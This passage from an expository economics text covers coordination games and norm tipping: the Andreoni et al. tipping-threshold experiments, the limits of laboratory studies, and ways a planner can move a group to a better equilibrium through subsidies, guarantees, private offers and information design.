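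Confederates don't have to decide whether being committed is worth it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups in which somebody had to go first at their own expense. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, six for each of nine conditions. Each society had twenty members, except in one condition, where each had ten.

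In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Members who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger if more of the society was choosing the other colour. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then members' payoffs changed one by one, at random, until everyone earned more from green. All members knew this would happen.

Take someone who now earns b more from green, and suppose a share x of the others choose green. This person fails to match with probability 1 − x after choosing green, and with probability x after choosing blue. Let p be the largest possible penalty, and suppose the actual penalty is p times the share of others who choose the other colour. The expected penalties are then p(1 − x)² for green and px² for blue, so

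gain from green = b − p(1 − x)² + px² = b − p(1 − 2x).

This is zero when

x = 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

A fixed penalty of p for every mismatch gives the same answer. Andreoni and colleagues used benefits of 14%, 40% and 54% of the penalty, which put the tipping threshold at 43%, 30% and 23%, respectively.

Somebody has to move before the threshold is reached, and that person loses money in the current round. Andreoni and colleagues assumed that people differ in how many rounds they think their own switch will bring the change forward. Call this number γ. Each of those rounds is worth another b, so the person's own threshold is

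0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p.

People go first if their threshold is zero or less, which requires γ to be at least p/b − 1. This minimum is about 6.1 rounds when the tipping threshold is 43%, 1.5 when it is 30% and 0.9 when it is 23%. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the players' behaviour that γ has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If γ is normally distributed, about 1% of people would go first at 43%, 55% at 30% and 68% at 23%. At 43%, a society of twenty would usually have nobody willing to go first, as in many of Granovetter's randomly drawn crowds.

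The model therefore predicts that the chance of change drops suddenly when the tipping threshold passes about 35%. The table shows how many of the six societies in each condition abandoned blue.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
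| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Ten members instead of twenty | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 |

The model's predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 societies (96%) in the first four conditions. When Andreoni and colleagues estimated it from half of the conditions, it also predicted behaviour accurately in the other half, and it correctly classified all ten of Centola's groups.

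The harmful norm survived in all six baseline societies, even though everyone knew that preferences were changing and everyone would eventually have earned more if all had chosen green. It also survived in five of the six societies whose members could have made change easier by setting a low penalty for others who failed to match. Members set the penalty too high for the norm to change and raised it over time, especially after paying a large one themselves. Each increase discouraged costly mismatches during a transition but also made the transition less likely.

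The last five conditions all had the baseline threshold of 43%, yet 16 of their 30 societies changed, so payoffs alone didn't decide the outcome. The two most successful measures gave people information about other people's preferences without changing what anyone would earn. One was a poll in round 14, when most members were likely to prefer green, and the other was a description of what members of other societies had preferred at each stage.

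Each condition had only six societies, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A difference of five societies to none in the baseline would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of three to none would arise about 9% of the time. The small societies also took longer to change and had the lowest average earnings of any condition.

Faster feedback may even have done harm, because fewer people tried to start a change when they could see at once that most others were still choosing blue. The reward went to the four members who had spent the longest choosing the colour that ended up dominant. It produced a group of early movers in all six societies, but only three crossed the threshold. Andreoni and colleagues point out that such a reward gives no incentive to the slightly more hesitant people who must follow.

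The first people to switch from blue tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in the societies that did change.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what each outcome was worth, so they could test how people with given thresholds behave but not what thresholds people have in ordinary life. Nobody in Centola's groups had grown up using one of the names or would have felt ashamed to use the other. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to an established practice can make people resist change more than the participants did.

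The stakes were also small. A mismatch in the naming game cost 10 cents, and Andreoni's participants earned about $36, including $10 for turning up, in a session of up to 75 minutes. Mäs and Nax found that people deviate less often when deviating costs them more. With more at stake, fewer people might therefore be willing to go first, and an established equilibrium might last longer than it does in a laboratory.

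Sessions were also short, and payoffs came almost at once. Outside the laboratory, the results of abandoning a norm may take years to appear. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) gives the example of female circumcision. Parents decide when a daughter is about eight, but learn how the decision affects her marriage prospects only when she is sixteen or older.

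An experiment with 195 people in groups of five tested the effect of delay. If enough members chose a new norm, those who had chosen it got 120 points and the others got nothing. If too few did, those who had chosen it got 20 and the others 100. The threshold was one person or three, depending on the round. In one part of the experiment, players who successfully changed the norm got 960 points a week later, while those who kept the old one got 800 immediately. Both the delay and the higher threshold made people less likely to choose the new norm.

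Gërxhani and Bruggeman also varied the chance that the change would go through once enough people supported it. Players saw average payoffs that already included this chance. Talking helped groups choose the better norm, but not necessarily when the chance was only 50%.

This last result is weak evidence of coordination failure. With a 50% chance, each person earned an average of 70 points if everyone supported the new norm and 100 if everyone kept the old one, so groups that stayed with the old norm were in the better equilibrium. Groups could miss a better equilibrium by keeping the old norm only when the chance was 90%, where the new norm yielded 110 points.

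A week is still short compared with the years that many norms take to change. In a longer experiment, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) found that a risk shared by the whole group can change its norms and make people cooperate more (*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*).

All of these games also reward people for doing what others do, so they don't test predictions for games like the crowding version. Heinemann and colleagues contrast their game with market-entry experiments, in which people want to enter only if few others do. If everyone else enters only when the market is large enough, the best reply may be to enter when it is small, because nobody else will. A simple cut-off is therefore a much less natural way to play in those experiments.

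## How can a group be moved to a better equilibrium?

Suppose a planner wants all ten players to join when joining costs 4.5. Everybody joining is already an equilibrium and is worth 45 in total. The planner has to remove the other equilibrium, in which nobody joins.

One way is to recruit people who will join regardless of what the others do. Five of them are enough to bring in the other five players. With only four, the remaining six can all stay out, because anyone who joined would be joining only four others and would lose 0.5. The four committed players would lose 1.5 each, so a campaign that stops one recruit short can leave the group worse off than no campaign. Centola's naming experiments found a similarly sharp difference between minorities just below and just above a tipping point.

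If the planner can't find five such people, it can pay five players to join. A player who gets slightly more than 4.5 for joining will join even if no one else does, so the five payments total about 22.5.

### Paying people in order

The planner can do the same for less by paying each person a different amount. The planner puts the players in an order that everybody knows and assumes that each player counts only on those ahead of her.

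| Place in the order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if only earlier players join | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Subsidy needed, just over | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these subsidies, the first player joins regardless of what the others do. The second player knows this and joins, then the third does, and so on. The sixth player needs no subsidy because she is sure that five others will join. Everyone joining is now the only equilibrium, and the subsidies cost about 12.5 in total. If the planner had to offer all ten players the same subsidy, each would need just over 4.5. The total would be about 45, which is as much as the group gains.

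Economists call such offers divide-and-conquer contracts. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied what happens when someone who makes offers to many people can't choose which equilibrium they play, or can't offer them different terms. In the calculation above, the person making the offers can't choose the equilibrium but can offer people different terms.

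If the planner can also charge fees, the later players' fees can fund the payments to the earlier ones. The sixth to tenth players would still join if they were charged slightly less than 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 respectively, which would raise almost 12.5 in total. The ten gains in the table add up to the potential when everybody joins, 45 − 10c, which is zero at a cost of 4.5. At any lower cost, the planner can make a profit.

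When thresholds differ, small subsidies can raise the total payoff a lot. The smallest equilibrium for the ten people who need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others has three members. A subsidy of just over 1.5 brings in one of the people who need five others, and just over 0.5 brings in a second. The third then joins without a subsidy, followed by the people who need six and seven. Subsidies of another 0.5 each bring in the last two. The planner spends about 3 in total and raises the total payoff before subsidies from 4.5 to 45. If people revise their choices over time, the planner can later stop most of these payments, because only the person who needs ten others would leave without one.

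The order in which a planner recruits people can matter too. Suppose joining costs Ann and Ben 3 each, Ben's company is worth 4 to Ann, and Ann's company is worth 8 to Ben. If the planner pays Ann 3 to join first, Ben will pay up to 5 to follow, and the planner makes 2. If Ben goes first, Ann will pay only 1, and the planner loses 2. It is better to start with the person who values company least, because the first person to join can't count on anyone following. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves a general version for games with a weighted potential, in which each player's gain from a switch is a fixed multiple of the change in the potential. On a network, the planner should start with people who value others' participation little relative to how much their own participation matters to others. The number of links a person has doesn't affect the ranking.

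Chan shows that these contracts remain optimal under any assumption about equilibrium selection that is at least as pessimistic for the planner as potential maximisation. A more optimistic planner might do better with cheaper offers, since the players may well choose the better equilibrium unaided.

The planner needs to know the players' costs. If the true cost is 5.5, the first player would lose 1 by joining alone even with her subsidy of 4.5, so she may stay out, and so may everybody else. The subsidies that work at a cost of 5.5 go to six players, fall from 5.5 to 0.5, and add up to 18. Allowing for an error of 1 in the cost raises the total subsidy by almost half.

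The subsidies also work when the players dislike the result. In the arms race the best responses are the same, so the same five payments would make everyone buy weapons and leave each player with −13.5 before subsidies. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) write in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* that Segal discusses contracts for which the smallest equilibrium is the efficient one for the players.

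### Guarantees

The planner can promise to cover people's losses if too few others join, instead of paying them to join. Suppose the planner promises any player who joins with fewer than five others slightly more than she loses. Joining then gives a higher payoff than staying out, whatever the others do, so everybody joins. Each player has then joined with nine others, so nobody has a loss and the planner pays nothing. The compensation has to exceed the loss because a lone joiner who only broke even would be indifferent, and nobody joining would still be an equilibrium.

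In *Adoption externalities as public goods*, Dybvig and Spatt (1983) studied choices of this kind, where one person's decision to adopt something affects others. They concluded that government may have a useful role even if no money can change hands in equilibrium, since one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others. A guarantee meets that restriction because it pays out only if the group fails to reach that equilibrium.

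An assurance contract makes a similar promise. If fewer than six players sign up, the project is cancelled and nobody has to join or pay. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, refunding pledges when a project misses its target. Nobody can lose by signing, but nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because a single signature makes no difference. A small payment to those who signed up for a failed project would remove this equilibrium.

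Deposit insurance is the best-known guarantee. In the model of Diamond and Dybvig, a depositor who is sure to get her money back has no reason to join a run. Dybvig (2022), in *Multiple Equilibria*, considers insurance the most effective protection and explains why two alternatives are less reliable. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but depositors may doubt that it will, for example if they think it might blame the shortage on fraud. A bank can also stop withdrawals during a run, but depositors who expect this may rush to withdraw before it does.

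The guarantee in the joining version also depends on how likely players think the planner is to pay. If they put the chance at only 90%, a lone joiner needs a promise of more than 5 to cover an expected loss of 4.5. The planner can reassure players by showing them that it has enough money to meet any claim. The total claim would be largest if exactly three players joined and lost 2.5 each, so a little over 7.5 is enough. That is less than the 12.5 needed for subsidies, and the planner expects to keep it.

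Partial cover can fail completely. If the planner pays at most 3 per person, someone who joins alone still loses 1.5, so nobody joining remains an equilibrium. Dybvig makes the same objection to limits on deposit insurance. When the American bank Continental Illinois got into trouble, many uninsured depositors ran, and regulators then covered most of them anyway, bearing the cost of full insurance for only part of the benefit.

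A guarantee is free only if everybody joining is an equilibrium without it. If joining costs 9.5, each player loses 0.5 even when all ten join. A promise to cover any loss would bring them all in, but the planner would have to pay out 5. Insured banks raise a similar problem if their investments are risky, which is why Dybvig says regulators must also keep them from taking too much risk.

### Can equals get equal pay?

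Identical players receive different amounts under the five subsidies, with one getting 4.5 and five getting nothing. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), Winter found that a firm must pay identical workers differently if their efforts are complements, its offers are public, and it wants to ensure at the lowest cost that they all work. He also found that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in pay.

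*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that the firm can do better with private offers than with public ones. In its example, two workers each have a task, and both get a bonus if both tasks succeed. A worker's task is certain to succeed if she works, which costs her 1, and has a 50% chance if she shirks. She needs a bonus of 2 to work if she is sure that her colleague will work, and 4 if she fears that her colleague will shirk. With public offers, the firm must pay one worker 4 and the other 2, for a total of 6.

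A worker who thinks her colleague is equally likely to work or shirk needs a bonus of only 2.67, which is less than the average of 2 and 4. The firm can create this uncertainty by choosing at random among three pairs of bonuses: 4 and 2.67, 2.67 and 2.67, or 2.67 and 2. Each worker sees only her own bonus. The first worker will work if she gets 4. If the second gets 2.67, she knows there is an even chance that the first got 4, so she works. By the same reasoning, the first worker then works for 2.67, and the second works for 2. The two bonuses total 5.56 on average. With a longer sequence of such pairs, the extreme bonuses become rare, both workers nearly always get 2.67, and the average total approaches 5.33.

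The saving is larger in the joining version. A player who considers every place in the order equally likely expects 4.5 others to be ahead of her, so if joining costs 4.5, almost any subsidy will persuade her. The planner must also make a private offer, with a very small probability, that is large enough for someone to join alone, because the other players' reasoning starts from that possibility. The planner's expected spending falls from 12.5 with public subsidies to almost nothing. If joining costs 5.5, each player needs a subsidy of about 1, for a total of 10, compared with 18 for public subsidies.

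Halac and colleagues show that private offers can do better for the firm than public ones only if workers can't prove to one another what they have been promised. They suggest this is one reason many firms forbid employees to discuss pay. Private offers can also make the planner's task harder. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if people see only their own offer and an unexpected one doesn't change their beliefs about what others were offered. The uncertainty helps the firm in Halac and colleagues' model because the firm commits to the whole scheme in advance and the workers know the odds.

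### A planner who has only information

A planner, such as a health authority or a regulator, may have no money to offer but know more than the players do. Suppose the cost of joining is −0.5 with probability 20% and 6.5 with probability 80%, and only the planner will learn which. Before learning the cost, the planner commits to a rule for sending messages. The players will then play the equilibrium in which the fewest players join.

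Ordinary models of persuasion require obedience, meaning that each player must be willing to follow her recommendation if she expects everyone else to follow theirs. The planner could meet this condition by always telling everyone to join, because the average cost is 5.1 and each player would have nine companions. But everyone ignoring the message and staying out would also be an equilibrium.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi replace obedience with a stricter condition, sequential obedience. The planner invites players in an order, which may be random. An invited player doesn't know her place in the order, but she must strictly gain from joining even if she expects only those invited before her to comply. The order is only part of the planner's rule, and the players still choose simultaneously.

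If the order is fixed and known, the first player expects no company and refuses at any positive cost. If all orders are equally likely, each player has anything from 0 to 9 predecessors with equal probability, which is the same uniform belief that produced the cut-off with private information. She expects 4.5 predecessors on average, so she accepts if the average cost, given that she has been invited, is below 4.5. No way of ordering the ten players works at a cost of 4.5 or more, because their predecessors add up to 45 in any order and so the ten expected gains can't all be positive.

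The planner should therefore invite everybody whenever the cost is −0.5, and as often as possible when it is 6.5, while keeping the average cost across all cases with invitations below 4.5. The planner can then invite everybody in just under 62.5% of the high-cost cases, so everybody joins almost 70% of the time.

| What the planner reveals | How often everybody joins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | never |
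| The exact cost | 20% |
| The best public message | 21.5% |
| The best private messages | almost 70% |

A public message works so poorly because everybody draws the same conclusion from it. It remains an equilibrium for nobody to join unless the average cost implied by the message is below zero.

Private messages that only tell people to join are not enough. In a construction by Morris and colleagues, the planner draws a starting number from a very wide range, puts the players in random order, and gives them consecutive numbers from there. Someone who sees 5,012 can't tell whether she is first or last. The planner sends the lowest numbers mostly when the cost is −0.5, so players who see them join whatever the others do. Players with slightly higher numbers know this and join too, and the same reasoning extends to all higher numbers. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that the simple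 noisy estimates used in global games are enough for large populations of identical players.

In this example, the planner does best by inviting everybody or nobody. Morris and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, even when players' payoffs differ, provided that they don't differ too much and the planner doesn't prefer partial participation. In their own example, two investors have costs of 7 and 8. A planner who can count on the best equilibrium gets 1.9 of them to invest on average, by sometimes recommending investment to only one. If the planner must plan for the worst equilibrium, the average can approach but not exceed 1.5, and the planner approaches it by inviting both or neither.

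### Is it enough to tell people what to do?

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) turns the all-or-nothing result into a quick procedure. It scores each possible state of the world by dividing the potential when everybody acts by the resulting welfare. The planner invites everybody to act in the states with the highest scores, down to the threshold at which the average potential reaches zero. The calculation time does not grow with the number of players.

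In one of Farhadi and Chli's examples, three people decide whether to be vaccinated, and the vaccine's benefits are either high or low. The procedure always recommends vaccination when the benefits are high, and does so 68% of the time when they are low. They point out that a public announcement with the same odds would fail, because someone who heard it would think the chance of high benefits was about 60% and would lose 0.17 by being the only one vaccinated.

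Private invitations containing only the words "get vaccinated" would fail for the same reason. Either everybody receives one or nobody does, so each recipient learns only what she would have learned from the announcement. Farhadi and Chli assume that an invited person expects earlier invitees to comply. Without that assumption, the invitations must include extra information, such as the consecutive numbers above.

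Their second example is closer to the joining version. Ten firms decide whether to adopt a technology whose value depends on how ready the market is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who assumes the best equilibrium recommends adoption above 0.28, while the robust rule recommends it from about 0.56. If the firms play the smallest equilibrium, the optimistic rule leads to no adoption. These results come from calculations, not observations of firms, so they show how much the optimistic assumption matters but not how often it is wrong.

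*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that when players are uncertain about payoffs, a planner can safely limit herself to obedient recommendations in every game only if she judges each rule by its best equilibrium. If she gives any weight to worse equilibria, there is a game in which telling players more than which action to take is strictly better.

His proof uses two players, each with a target action they don't know. One of them, chosen at random, wants to hit their target. The other wants to hit if the first hits and miss if the first misses. If the planner tells both players their targets but not their roles, each wants only to match the other, averaging over the two roles, so both hitting and both missing are equilibria. If she also reveals the roles, the first player hits for certain and the second therefore hits too.

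When everyone already knows the payoffs, however, no message can help a planner who expects the worst, so she loses nothing by using plain recommendations. Players can always ignore what she says and play any equilibrium of the original game. If all ten players know that the cost is 4.5, no announcement, public or private, can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody joins.

### Promising to speak later

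The planner may do better if she can release information over time. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) studies a large population whose members see current participation but can revise their choice only at random moments. The planner says nothing as long as people join when they get the chance. If participation falls too far behind, she releases a public signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. For example, the signal might have a 99% chance of raising the probability of a low cost by 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of lowering it by 9.9 points.

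If beliefs are close to the point where joining is worthwhile whatever others do, one such signal will probably carry them past it. People who revise after that will join, so someone deciding now expects them to join and joins too. If beliefs are further away, the planner can follow one signal with another, and the same reasoning applies backwards through the sequence of signals. Koh and colleagues prove that this policy makes the path with the highest participation the only equilibrium whenever joining would be worthwhile for someone who expected all later movers to join. Everybody then joins, so the planner never has to send a signal.

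Silence backed by a promise is much better at keeping a group together than at starting one. Suppose the payoff from joining is 9 times the share of people who have joined, minus the cost, and people care about the future almost as much as the present. Someone who joins now is committed until her next chance to revise her choice, and on average half the current outsiders will still be outside during that time. If a share A has already joined, she gains from joining when the expected cost is below 4.5(1 + A). This limit rises from 4.5 when nobody has joined to 9 when everybody has. If the expected cost is above the limit, the planner has to reveal something immediately.

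Unlike an insurer, this planner has no reason to break her promise. Even the bad signal leaves beliefs at a level where the policy still works, so she loses nothing by sending it. The policy requires a possible state of the world in which joining is worthwhile whatever others do, and the proof assumes that everyone has the same payoffs. People must also reason through a long chain of signals that they never see.

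Koh and colleagues stress that the policy selects the equilibrium with the highest participation, whether or not the players prefer it. A planner who wanted an arms race could also use the policy, as long as there was some chance that buying weapons would be worthwhile for each player whatever the others did.
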